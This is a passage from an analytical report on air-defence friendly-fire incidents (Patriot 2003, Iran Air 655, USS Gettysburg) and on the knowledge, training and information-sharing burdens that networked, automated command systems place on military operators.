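Hawley gave a fuller account of the F/A-18 in 2017. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at each target before the system fired. They left Patriot in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge of the air battle at the battalion command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers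 to ready."

The tactical director meant only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thought the tactical director either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The missile flew towards a target that did not exist. Near the end of its flight it switched on its seeker, which found the F/A-18.

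The interference alone would not have fired a missile, because the launchers were on standby. The tactical director was also working from a track and a battery mode that both came from elsewhere. The track was false, and the director's order, an ordinary one, would have been harmless if the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode. Hawley doubted that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

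Hawley gave a different account in 2007, and again in his 2011 article for Armed Forces Journal, writing that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. On that account, the radar was tracking a real aircraft and the software mislabeled it, so better classification might have saved the pilot. On the 2017 account, the track did not belong to the aircraft, and the remedy would have been to reject interference earlier or to stop a launcher from firing as soon as it became ready. The 2017 version is more detailed and gives a physical cause, so the earlier one-line descriptions may be loose summaries.

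The accounts also disagree about when keeping the launchers on standby became standard practice in some units. Hawley wrote in 2011 that this happened after both shoot-downs, but in 2017 he placed it between them. Both could be true if a few units began the practice after the Tornado shoot-down and others followed later. The 2017 date fits better with the order to the launchers, which would have had little effect unless they were already on standby. The Army later replaced the practice with a control called Weapon Safe.

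The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2004. Its full report is classified, but Hawley's 2007 report quotes two unclassified recommendations. The Board wanted Patriot to move towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy that would give operators awareness and control of engagements, and it wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios with surprises they had not been told about. Both recommendations make sense whether the F/A-18 was mislabelled or the missile track was false, so they do not show which of Hawley's accounts is right.

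### The track numbers of Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. About seven minutes later, missiles from the ship hit the airliner, which had some 290 people on board. In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, Fogarty (1988) reconstructed those minutes for US Central Command from testimony and tapes from Aegis, the ship's radar and combat system.

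Aegis detected the airliner at 47 nautical miles, and Vincennes reported it to other ships as track 4474. The number soon changed to 4131, probably because the frigate Sides was tracking the same aircraft and the network kept only one number. About two minutes before the launch, a fire-control operator selected 4474 for five seconds. By then that number belonged to a contact 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots and 11,900 feet.

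An operator who remembered the old number could therefore have asked about the airliner and received accurate data about a different aircraft. It is uncertain whether anyone aboard acted on such data. Two crew members recalled the airliner flying at about 445 or 450 knots, close to the distant contact's speed, whereas the tapes recorded about 380. But both recalled a height of 7,800 feet, which does not fit the distant contact's reading. The airliner passed through 7,800 feet twice, once while climbing and once while falling after it was hit. The two men may have remembered one of those readings and placed it at the wrong moment.

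The airliner's misidentification had a separate cause. When the operator responsible for identification queried the aircraft, a reply appeared with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the Aegis tapes held only the airliner's civilian code. The operator had set the IFF equipment to accept replies from the area around Bandar Abbas, and that area did not move with the airliner as it flew away. Radio signals were also travelling unusually far that day. The reply may therefore have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport.

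The operator announced a possible F-14 over an internal voice circuit, and another member of the crew added the label to the track on the ship's large screens. Anyone who looked at the screens afterwards saw the label but not the doubtful reply it was based on.

The large screens could not show changes in height as they happened. The height figures were on smaller readouts, which showed the airliner climbing steadily, but one operator kept calling out that it was descending. The ship's senior air-defence officer passed this on to the captain, Will Rogers, without checking his own readout. The large screens also showed the airliner's corridor as a single line, although it was 20 miles wide. Rogers found it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre, although this was well inside the corridor.

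Other people nearby judged the aircraft correctly. Two of the crew on Sides thought it was a regular airliner. One of them recalled telling the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of Sides decided that the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention to another one. On Vincennes, someone jumped up and told Rogers that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the warning.

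Reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had been decisive. He also argued that Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft much the same way if it had been unidentified rather than a supposed F-14, because it had come from a military airfield, was heading for his ship and did not answer warnings.

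Crowe's argument is stronger for the label than for the height, because a steady climb would have given some reason to doubt an attack. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's combat system. Unlike the 2003 Patriot crews, who accepted wrong output from their equipment, the crew of Vincennes overrode correct data with their own wrong reports. Telling crews to trust the system less might therefore have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the airliner.

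### USS Gettysburg and the missing replies

Late on 21 December 2024 (GMT), the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew had ejected, and the other passed just behind a second jet. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, reported that Gettysburg had also targeted a third Super Hornet but had not fired.

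A ship of this kind has two main ways to recognise a friendly jet electronically. IFF queries the jet's transponder, and a data link called Link 16 carries the jet's own report of its position and identity. Both had been failing for weeks. That evening Link 16 went down at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9 p.m., more than two hours before the shots. The IFF faults included stale data and replies that the system did not match with radar tracks shared between ships, according to the investigation as quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

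The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift of watchstanders had taken over while the jets were returning, and that none of them knew IFF was not working. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown. The crew also believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and eventually identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile.

It mattered that they did not know, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 90 per cent of the aircraft approaching a carrier are friendly and that working IFF gets a reply from 99 per cent of the friendly ones. Of every 1,000 aircraft, 9 friendly ones and all 100 others will give no reply, so an aircraft that does not reply has only about an 8 per cent chance of being friendly. If IFF is not working at all, a missing reply gives no information, and the chance is still 90 per cent. The screen looks the same in both cases, so a report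 on the state of the equipment can matter more than anything the equipment displays.

Other sources of evidence were also weaker than usual. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. The crew had lost several kinds of evidence at about the same time, which makes error more likely than if each source failed independently.

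Some people on the carrier had better information. At 11.25 p.m. the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, and by then both missiles were long gone.

In a short public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blamed the incident on too little integrated training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the strike group. The summary did not mention Link 16 or IFF. But according to TWZ, a Navy officer who briefed reporters said that the IFF problem had also affected other ships and that the Navy had worked to have the software fixed.

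The investigators put more weight on the captain's decision. They judged it wrong given all the information available to him, and neither responsible nor prudent. They also acknowledged the failing equipment and wrote that action at several levels could have prevented the shooting. The way the jets' pilots flew and talked should have raised doubts about the threat label. Better-informed watchstanders could have looked for those signs, but a crew that wrongly believes both identification systems are working has less reason to look.

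### Separating network faults from human ones

These cases are hard to sort by cause because a network fault often does harm only when a crew or commander responds to it badly. Separating the faults is still useful because a software repair will not fix a poor handover between shifts. In equipment and network faults, the crew receives wrong information or does not receive correct information. Crew faults are failures to use the information that was available. Training and command faults are earlier choices that left the crew badly prepared.

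| Case | Equipment and network | Crew | Training and command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Software gave a jet a missile label | Accepted the label and fired | The organisation encouraged fast firing and unquestioning trust |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Interference reportedly produced a false missile track | The tactical director readied launchers that were set to fire automatically | Commanders used standby as a safety catch in automatic mode |
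| Iran Air 655, 1988 | An IFF reply probably came from another aircraft; the large screens lacked height | Reported a climbing aircraft as descending and did not check | A changed watch organisation put an inexperienced officer in a key post |
| Super Hornet, 2024 | Link 16 and IFF were unreliable | Misidentified the jet despite evidence that it was friendly | The ship had little time with its group, and reports of faults did not travel properly |

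One way to judge a fault's importance is to imagine the event without it. The Patriot battery would not have launched without the false track, which gave it an apparent ballistic missile to engage, or without the order to the launchers. It would therefore be misleading to call the loss of the F/A-18 purely a machine error or purely a human one. The airliner is a harder case because, as Crowe argued, Rogers might have fired on an unidentified aircraft anyway. For Gettysburg, a working IFF system would probably have identified the jets. A warning at the change of shift might also have been enough, and would have taken almost no effort.

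Officials have tended to blame people near the end of the chain. An Army board recommended reprimanding the Patriot tactical director for failing to stop the missile after launch. Hawley called this hindsight bias, since the crew had done what their training and commanders had taught them. After the loss of Flight 655, Crist issued a letter of censure to the senior air-defence officer on Vincennes, but the Secretary of Defense ordered it withdrawn. The Navy relieved the captain of Gettysburg in January 2025.

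It is sometimes fair to hold the operator at the end of the chain responsible. The officer on Vincennes could have checked the airliner's height on his own console. The Patriot tactical director had no comparable readout to expose the interference, although Hawley's account leaves open whether the director should have remembered which mode the batteries were in. A reasonable test is whether the person could have discovered the fault with the equipment and time available. To apply it, investigators must reconstruct what was on each screen. Fogarty could do this only in part because the tapes did not record the displays that Rogers and his closest advisers were using.

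The cases are also a biased sample, because investigators study faults that end in a shoot-down, while a crew who correctly ignore a false track may leave only a line in a log. Hawley mentioned anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War, and wrote in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. The evidence shows several ways a network fault can lead to a wrong decision, but not what proportion of such faults do.

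A more recent case cannot yet go in the table. On 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait during the war with Iran, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six aircrew survived. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cited unnamed sources in reporting that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. CENTCOM declined to comment on the fighter while the investigation continued. *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*, in New Lines Magazine, reported that most opinion pointed to a Patriot. A fighter pilot and a Patriot crew would have had different sensors, displays and chances to check the target, so it is too early to say whether a network fault was involved.

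## What operators have to know

The tactical director in the F/A-18 shoot-down needed to remember that the Patriot batteries were in automatic mode, and the watchstanders on Gettysburg needed to know that IFF was not working. Both facts concerned their own side's equipment, and each changed the meaning of what was on the screen. Operators of networked, automated systems have to know a great many such facts, which counts against the common argument for automation that more capable software leaves a crew with less to learn. Hawley reported that Patriot's developers were wrong to expect automation to reduce training requirements.

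### The cases that automation leaves

Suppose an air defence crew judges 1,000 tracks a month, of which 980 are routine and 20 are ambiguous. Without automation, a new crew member can be useful after learning a few simple rules, such as that an aircraft in a safe corridor with a valid IFF reply is friendly. Software that handles the routine tracks correctly removes every decision the newcomer could have made and leaves the crew with the 20 that the rules don't clearly settle.

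The crew also need to know more about each of those 20 tracks than they did before. An anti-aircraft gunner who was unsure about a distant shape had only the shape to think about, but a Patriot crew who doubt a "ballistic missile" label also have to think about the software. They may need to know which speeds and heights produce that label, whether the track came from their own radar, and how old the data are.

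Automation makes some knowledge unnecessary. Nobody in a Patriot control station has to calculate where a missile will meet its target, because the computer does this without needing the crew to take over. The crew need to know more for tasks such as identifying aircraft, where the software leaves difficult cases to them or gets some wrong without any sign of error.

People also learn what normal looks like from routine cases. Hawley borrowed a phrase from the psychologist James Reason, the "Catch-22 of human supervisory control". Operators are there to take over when the automation fails, but they get little practice while it works.

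Modes give a crew more to learn because the same order can have different effects in different modes. Suppose a crew can give five orders, and the effect of each depends on whether the battery is in semi-automatic or automatic mode and whether its launchers are on standby or ready. The crew then has 20 effects to learn instead of five, or 40 if the effects also depend on whether the link to the battalion is up.

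*A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) divides an operator's knowledge into two main types. Explicit knowledge comes from the current display. Mental-model knowledge is what operators carry in their heads, including rules for drawing conclusions from the display. In one example, a pilot on the final approach sees that the flaps are not fully extended and the wheels are up. The pilot knows the rule for landing, and so concludes that the aircraft must climb away and try again.

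According to Hawley's 2017 account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director needed to know which mode the batteries were in and what a ready launcher does in that mode. Training can teach crews how launchers behave in each mode months in advance. But the mode may change during a watch, so crews must learn the current mode from a display or a colleague.

In a network, some of what a crew must know concerns equipment they have never used, such as a misaligned radar that causes a duplicate track. Their knowledge can also go out of date when another unit changes its software. The crew must then relearn how far to trust that unit's "hostile" labels, and they may not be told about the change.

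Hawley collected similar observations about other Army equipment. A 2005 Army assessment of Command Post of the Future, a command workstation then in use in Iraq, called for soldiers with a wider "intellectual bandwidth". The same year, a RAND study of the Army's networked Stryker brigades warned that such systems could hinder soldiers in combat who had not learned to use them well. These are judgements rather than measurements, but they come from people looking at different equipment.

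### Command posts that the staff had to integrate

The staff of a command post have to work with many systems at once, often ones that were not designed to work together, whereas a battery crew can at least learn one main system well. In *The New Equipment is Here, Now Comes the Hard Part*, Hawley and Swehla (2018) reported on how staffs coped with this during the Network Integration Evaluations, twice-yearly exercises in which a brigade used the US Army's tactical network and new command equipment in the field.

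The exercises began in 2011, and an Army Research Laboratory team supported the brigade-level work at Fort Bliss, Texas, from 2013 to 2017. The Army's chief of staff had worried that modern command posts were overloading the people in them. The team studied whether commanders and staff felt overloaded, why, and what might help.

The researchers watched command posts at work, interviewed commanders and staff officers, and ran focus groups. They also talked to the soldiers and contractors who kept the network running, and read entries in the exercise database. A military analyst went with them to explain what the staff were doing, and specialists from the network's main contractor joined them for the later exercises. Hawley and Swehla called the method ethnographic, meaning that researchers observe people in their normal surroundings with as few preconceptions as possible. They chose it because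 a staff works as a team, and testing one person at one machine would miss much of what the team does.

Cognitive load is the total mental load that a work setting places on commanders and staff. It differs from the workload of a console operator, who may have too many actions to perform. A commander is more likely to struggle to work out what is going on. Intrinsic load comes from the job itself, such as judging whether an enemy column will reach a bridge first. Extraneous load comes from badly designed or badly connected equipment and from users' lack of expertise. An officer faces extraneous load when a map overlay will not transfer to another screen and the bridge has to be redrawn by hand. Cognitive load theory treats the two loads as additive, so a staff with a demanding job has less capacity left for awkward equipment.

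Hawley and Swehla combined this with a model of four activities. Commanders have to make sense of the world and act on it flexibly. Since they do both through equipment, they also have to make sense of the equipment and use it flexibly. Using it flexibly takes more than learning which buttons to press. An officer who has to stop and puzzle over the equipment is no longer thinking about the enemy.

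The team found that many people felt overloaded, mostly when events moved fast or took a unit by surprise. Company commanders were among the worst affected because they have no formal staff. So were battle captains, the officers who coordinate information going into and out of battalion and brigade command posts. One battle captain in an artillery battalion counted 13 sources that he had to combine. He did not know the strengths and weaknesses of each, so he asked their operators when there was time. Thirteen sources make 78 pairs that could disagree, and to settle a disagreement he would need some idea of how each source goes wrong.

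One battle captain had no preparation for the role, and the Army had no formal course for it. Another was a second lieutenant with less than a year's service. The officers responsible for integrating the command post's information were therefore often among those who knew least about its sources.

The study traced the extraneous load to three causes. The first was the functionality of the individual systems. Many were hard to use or not reliable enough, and staff had to make up for missing functions.

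The systems were also poorly integrated, so staff often could not share maps or overlays between systems or between levels of command. Units had to fit new equipment into their procedures. Many used it as they had used the old equipment, then complained of working harder for the same results.

A U.S. Army article about the evaluation in late 2013 gives an example from maintenance. A company's signal technician could maintain the existing command equipment and might have managed any one of the new systems as well. But according to Richard Tauson, a researcher at the laboratory, the new systems together required more knowledge and skill than any one soldier could reasonably have. Testers who added each new system separately might have passed them all.

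Hawley and Swehla explained that the Army had not caught this earlier because each programme manager paid for a human-factors assessment of their own system, and no manager was responsible for the command post as a whole. The staff had to integrate the systems themselves in the middle of an exercise.

The third cause was a lack of training and experience. When the researchers asked staff whether they had received formal training on their workstations, the most common answer was no. Most had taught themselves while the exercise was starting up. Hawley and Swehla thought the largest single source of extraneous load was arguably that people did not know how to use the systems, alone or as a team.

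Some of the evidence has more than one possible explanation. Paper maps were back in command posts that had once excluded them. The general in charge of the exercises said he could get the gist of a situation from a well-arranged paper display in under 30 seconds, but not as readily from the digital ones. Another officer pointed to his map board and said, "That's where we do our thinking." The digital displays may have been worse at showing a situation at a glance, or the officers may just have had more practice with paper. Hawley and Swehla left the question open.

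They were equally unsure about data sharing, where they saw obvious failures but could not say how many came from the equipment and how many from users who did not know how to operate it. To find out, they would have needed to compare trained and untrained staffs using the same systems. They did not measure mental load either, so the ranking of causes is a judgement by experienced observers. Interviews are also limited because people cannot describe knowledge they do not realise they lack. One company commander said, "Sometimes, I don't know what I'm missing."

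The exercises may also have exaggerated the problem, since a brigade that receives a lot of unfamiliar equipment at once is likely to struggle more than one that has used it for years. But Hawley and Swehla noted similar results at the Army's combat training centres, where ordinary units used versions of the same equipment. It is fairly safe to conclude that staffs were doing integration work that nobody had prepared them for. The study provides far weaker evidence about how much staffs would have gained from better equipment alone.

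### The tests of Patriot and other command systems

The Army had meanwhile tried to correct many of the faults in Patriot that the 2003 shoot-downs had exposed. It put the changes into a software package called Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), which it tested between the summer of 2006 and February 2007. The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, described the test in *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*.

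In the test, Patriot intercepted two ballistic missile targets and a cruise missile target in live firings. The test unit also carried out sustained field operations, fought simulated air battles and took part in a demonstration of links with other air and missile defence systems. The Army had only one suitable simulator, so it could not test more than one battery at a time and could have learned little from the simulated battles about how batteries interact. The test also included a new battalion coordination centre. Hawley said that if the centre proved successful, it would take over firing decisions from the two people in a battery's control station.

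Hawley, whose team took part in the test as evaluators, reported that friendly-fire engagements and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". These conditions included dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections. Even with better software, crews sometimes still had to work out whether the picture in front of them was wrong.

DOT&E found that Patriot worked with other systems much better than it had in a 2002 demonstration. But it also found that PDB-6 had increased the workload of some operators, and that some operations required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. According to Hawley, the Army's own evaluators also concluded that the demands on operators exceeded the standard. He inferred that without changes to training, Patriot would be too complex for its crews to use effectively. His conclusion is broader than DOT&E's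 finding, which applied only to some operations.

A gap between a system's demands and its operators' training standard can mean that the demands are high or that the standard is low. Both may have been true of Patriot. The Army board that investigated the 2003 shoot-downs had already called the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

The test crews were also badly prepared. They completed their training events without reaching the performance goals, and testers rewrote parts of the test to work around the crews' weaknesses. Hawley warned that when this happens, nobody can tell whether poor results reflect the system or the crew. The test is therefore doubtful evidence of what PDB-6 could have done with expert crews, but better evidence that the Army's usual preparation did not produce them.

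Later tests had similar results, so the conclusion does not rest on a single test with one ill-prepared unit. After the next version, PDB-6.5, was tested in 2009 and 2010, DOT&E reported that Patriot's complexity had exceeded "current operator capabilities and training". In 2017, after the test of PDB-8, DOT&E found that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements, and that the same had been true in the tests of PDB-6, PDB-6.5 and PDB-7.

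Patriot intercepted all five of its targets in the PDB-8 test. This shows that the equipment could hit what the crews aimed at, but it is weaker evidence that the crews could interpret a confusing air picture. DOT&E still recommended that future flight tests use unannounced launches and test units with the same mix of proficiency as ordinary ones.

The problem lasted so long partly for administrative reasons. Hawley explained that when a test revealed an equipment fault, the programme manager had to produce a plan to correct it. The Army's evaluators could report a training fault to the commands responsible for training, but they had no authority to demand a plan.

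Other systems besides Patriot also placed heavy demands on the units using them. In 2006 the Army Test and Evaluation Command briefed the Army's vice chief of staff on Army Battle Command and Enablers, a system of systems for command posts. The command had seen no sign that units could spare the time, resources or people to train adequately on their digital systems, let alone use them fully. The briefing is unpublished and Hawley quotes only its conclusion, so it is unclear how the testers reached it.

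The briefing considers training time, which the Patriot tests leave out. If crews need more expertise than the standard provides, raising the standard will work only if units have time to meet it. Twelve years later, Hawley and Swehla asked whether the Army could provide all the training that its new networked systems required, and they did not have an answer.

In *User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop*, Ratanaphruks (2026) scored ten US defence software programmes on how well their contracts and development methods supported user involvement, and on how well the software turned out. Programmes that scored higher on support for user involvement tended to score higher on the software too. One intelligence system was so hard to use that it drove users towards commercial alternatives. An artillery system that human-factors specialists had worked on did well, despite coming from more traditional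 contractors.

If the pattern is real, some of what operators have to learn results from avoidable procurement choices. But the evidence is thin. Ratanaphruks relied on public sources and pointed out that newer programmes may score well because their faults have had less time to appear. She works for a consultancy that advises defence contractors, some of which might benefit from the buying methods that scored well. The study tested no operators, so it cannot show whether networked command systems have become easier to learn since the Patriot tests.

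### When hiding complexity works

One objection is that operators should not need to know so much, because good design hides complexity. A child can use the telephone network, even though it is a system of systems whose exchanges, cables and radio masts belong to rival companies. Air defence crews might reasonably ask for systems that are as easy to use.

Hawley and Swehla were sceptical of the demand to "make it intuitive". They argued that people find a new smartphone easy largely because they have used similar devices before. They added that an intuitive workstation will not make anyone a better commander, just as an intuitive word processor does not make anyone a better writer. That is true, but a better design could still spare commanders from learning about data formats.

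They also argued that simple solutions usually just hide complexity from users, which can lead to unpleasant "surprises" later. But the telephone also hides its complexity, and its users seldom suffer much for it, so hiding complexity must be safe under some conditions.

A telephone caller can usually tell when a call has failed, because the line is dead or a stranger answers, and can easily try again. An engineer elsewhere repairs the fault, and the caller never has to know what it was. A crew looking at a false track may have none of these advantages. The track looks real, the crew may have only seconds to act, and a missile can kill someone before any engineer hears of the fault.

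Moses and Shamo proposed a formal test that captures the first of these conditions. An operator cannot know everything that a complex system might do, so they asked for something less. The operator's knowledge must be adequate, meaning that whenever the system is in an unacceptable state, the operator can recognise it. It must also be sound, meaning that whatever the operator concludes is true. If K(p) stands for "the operator knows that p", the two requirements are:

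- Adequacy: if the state is bad, then K(the state is bad).
- Soundness: if K(p), then p is true.

Both must hold in every state the system can reach. One way to check is to look for two states, one acceptable and one not, that give the operator the same information. Moses and Shamo imagined a cost-cutting designer who gives a pilot a single indicator for "wheels up". The indicator is off both when the wheels are locked down for landing and while they are still moving. The pilot cannot tell these two states apart, so the design hides information the pilot needs.

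A car's warning light for low brake fluid shows how hiding a system's workings from its operator can succeed or fail. The driver doesn't need to understand hydraulics as long as the light comes on when the fluid is critically low. But a broken light stays off even when the fluid is low, so the driver, relying on a rule that had always worked, wrongly concludes that there is enough fluid.

Gettysburg's crew were in much the same position as that driver. A reliable indicator of the state of the IFF equipment could have warned them that a missing reply meant little, without anyone having to learn how a transponder works. So the objection has some force, and crews may need a good deal of their knowledge only because their displays leave out something simple.

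The false missile track of 2003 is harder to deal with. The software could not identify the track as interference, so a warning based on the same data would not have helped. The display could have shown the evidence behind the track, such as how many radars had detected the object and for how long, but the crew would have needed to know how to weigh it. Design can help operators notice when the automation is wrong, but they still need the expertise to interpret what they see.

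Barry Strauch, whom Hawley and Swehla cite, argued that developers should build systems to suit the expertise that operators are likely to have. Hawley and Swehla replied that a system limited in this way might not be good enough for its task, which could well be true of a defence against ballistic missiles. But a system that needs more expertise than its crews have will also fall short of its designed performance, so Strauch's point still matters when developers decide whether to add another mode or function.

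Moses and Shamo leave out the time operators need to draw conclusions, which matters a great deal in air defence. Suppose a new display hides the state of the data link and saves a crew two seconds on each of 1,000 tracks. On five of those tracks the link has failed, and the crew need an extra 60 seconds to work out why the data look odd. The display still saves more than 28 minutes overall, so a designer who looks at average times will approve of it. But if the crew have 15 seconds to stop an engagement, they will be too late on all five tracks.

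## How networks change the work of sharing information

A data link takes up a crew's time even when it works, because somebody has to deal with the information it delivers. According to the theory of network-centric warfare, sharing information makes a force more effective, and in one large set of air combat trials it did so by a wide margin. But in a headquarters exercise, the officers who emailed the most people tended to know less about what was going on.

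### What one message involves

Suppose a battle captain in a brigade command post is checking a convoy's route when a scout reports three vehicles near a bridge. She first has to notice the report, which may be one line in a busy chat window. Then she has to decide whether the bridge matters to the convoy and how far to trust the scout, who may have seen the vehicles ten minutes ago in poor light. Another unit has reported two vehicles a kilometre away. If both units saw the same group, there are probably two or three vehicles, but if they saw different groups, there are five. She works out who else needs to know and retypes the report for a system that can't import it from the chat. Then she goes back to the convoy's route and tries to remember which roads she has already checked.

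Suppose, hypothetically, that a captain receives 60 messages an hour. She can read and dismiss 54 of them in 10 seconds each, the other 6 take two minutes each, and she needs 15 seconds to get back to her own task after every message. Handling the messages takes 36 minutes of each hour. If a new link doubles the traffic and every added message is irrelevant, she would need 61 minutes an hour to handle them all, and she would have no more useful information than before.

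The hourly total also doesn't show the peaks in workload, which occur because reports tend to arrive together when something happens. If half of the original 60 messages came within ten minutes, they would take about 18 minutes to handle. Filters and AI summaries can reduce the reading, but somebody still has to reconcile conflicting reports.

### Accurate reports that came late

Bowman and Thomas (2009), in *Cognitive Impact of a C4ISR Tactical Network*, studied this kind of work in the field with 39 soldiers from Fort Benning, Georgia, who formed two reconnaissance platoons and a company headquarters. (C4ISR is the military's abbreviation for command, communications, computers and intelligence-gathering.) The soldiers had to find and report on a live opposing force that followed a script.

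Both platoons had radios, portable computers or messaging devices, ground robots and pictures from drones. One platoon represented a future force with connected devices, so other members could receive a robot's pictures. In the other platoon, only the robot's operator could see its pictures, and he had to describe them by voice.

The researchers compared reports with the recorded positions of both sides, and the leader of the opposing force rated each report's quality. The connected platoon sent 37 reports and the other platoon sent 35. He rated 92 per cent of the connected platoon's reports and about 89 per cent of the other's as medium or high, a difference that was not statistically significant. But written reports arrived an average of 6 minutes and 11 seconds after the time the soldiers had noted in them.

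Some of the reporting delay came before a report was sent. Soldiers had to combine what they saw with what the sensors showed, and to put pictures into words. They passed this to a platoon sergeant at the vehicles, who merged information from several squads and typed a formatted report once he had enough information. Observers found that reports were sent at least two minutes after the times noted in them. Faulty devices and the network caused the rest of the delay.

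In one case, a platoon warned another that enemy vehicles had left a village about two miles from the second platoon. By the time the message arrived, the vehicles were already close to its soldiers. A vehicle moving at 20 miles an hour covers two miles in six minutes, so an accurate report of the enemy's position can arrive too late to be useful.

Bowman and Thomas concluded that the devices gave soldiers better information but made them less aware of their immediate surroundings. One soldier complained of "way too many soldier icons" on his screen. Soldiers who suspected a cyber attack, which the researchers had arranged, stopped using the affected device and went back to the radio. They stayed in touch, but their reports became slightly slower and less complete, largely because they needed time to restart equipment and catch up on the mission.

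Members of the connected platoon trusted their network less than members of the other platoon did. They were also less satisfied with their own performance, scoring it 53 out of 100, compared with 74 in the other platoon. The comparison is weak because either of two problems could explain these differences. The cyber attackers concentrated on the connected platoon because their own link to the other platoon's network was too slow, and the connected platoon's wrist-worn messaging device often failed.

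Both platoons had a network, so the study can't show how much the network improved accuracy, although Bowman and Thomas gave it much of the credit. The six-minute delay is better evidence because it was measured directly, though only on one set of immature equipment.

### The same map and different conclusions

Even a prompt message may not produce a shared understanding. When the network shows two officers the same symbol for an enemy bridging unit, the intelligence officer may expect a river crossing that night while the supply officer sees only a road to avoid. Whether they reach the same view of the battle depends on what each already knows, what each has to decide and whether they talk about it.

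*Battle Command Teams' Workload, Situational Understanding, and Shared Mental Models* (Sterling and Burns, 2005) reports an experiment at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in June 2004. Commanders from division level down to company level fought a simulated campaign on a prototype of the Army's future command system. They had 13 days of training and pilot tests, followed by six days of experimental runs. In daily surveys, each commander rated his own understanding of the situation and picked the two greatest threats to the operation from a list of 22, which included enemy air defence, friendly communications, terrain and time.

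Commanders at the two higher levels rated their understanding at around 70 per cent of the maximum, and their ratings rose slightly over time. Agreement about the main threats was low at the start and did not improve. Commanders at the least experienced level agreed the most.

These findings show that a commander's confidence in his own understanding is poor evidence that his colleagues share it, but they don't prove that the commanders misunderstood the situation. Agreement was a demanding test, since two people each choosing two items at random from 22 would have only about an 18 per cent chance of sharing even one. An aviation commander and a supply commander may also have good reasons to worry about different things. Sterling and Burns had no agreed correct answer to compare the choices with, and their teams were newly formed and lightly trained.

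Sometimes the data are not really shared. John Garstka, a leading proponent of network-centric warfare, told AFCEA that US forces invading Iraq in 2003 had a clear picture of friendly units but a much vaguer one of the enemy. The two pictures were on different networks, and he acknowledged that this separation caused some of the commanders' main difficulties.

Unclear authority adds more work, because people who disagree about a report must first find out who can settle it. Suppose an Army battery labels a track hostile and an Air Force command post labels it friendly. If the command post has authority over identification, one call may be enough. If neither has it, one must persuade the other or they must find a common superior while the aircraft keeps flying. In a network of 12 units, the other 11 each need a line to the unit in charge of identification, but if no unit is in charge, any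 of the 66 pairs may have a dispute to resolve.

A person who spots an error may also lack the power to correct it. In the Gettysburg incident, a lawyer noticed the friendly symbols, but the order to cease fire came from the battle watch captain. Bowman and Thomas saw a milder version of this problem in the platoons they studied. Leaders would not let the soldiers who operated sensors change the unit's tactics to put the equipment where it would work best. The researchers had not expected this to cause frustration.

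### Air combat with and without Link 16

The strongest evidence for networks comes from fighter pilots. In the mid-1990s, at the request of Congress, the US Air Force compared F-15 fighters that had only voice radio with F-15s that also had the Link 16 data link. The trials covered more than 12,000 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft), flown during regular pilot training. They ranged from two fighters against two to eight against 16, by day and by night. In every trial, a radar plane supported the F-15s and their opponents had only voice radio.

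| Conditions | Enemy aircraft "killed" per F-15 lost, voice only | With Link 16 as well |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 |

Link 16 improved the F-15s' kill ratio by a factor of about 2.6, both by day and by night. By day, their own losses fell from about 32 to about 12 for every 100 enemy aircraft they "shot down".

The trials did not show what caused the improvement, so the Office of Force Transformation asked RAND to investigate. The resulting study, published in 2005, examined an engagement between four F-15s and four enemy fighters, with the radar plane nearby, for a total of nine aircraft to track. A voice channel can carry about three track reports every ten seconds, so reporting all nine takes about 30 seconds. The analysts treated a report more than ten seconds old as useless in a dogfight, so the channel could keep at most three of the nine aircraft up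 to date. Link 16 has 128 time slots a second, and each can carry one track.

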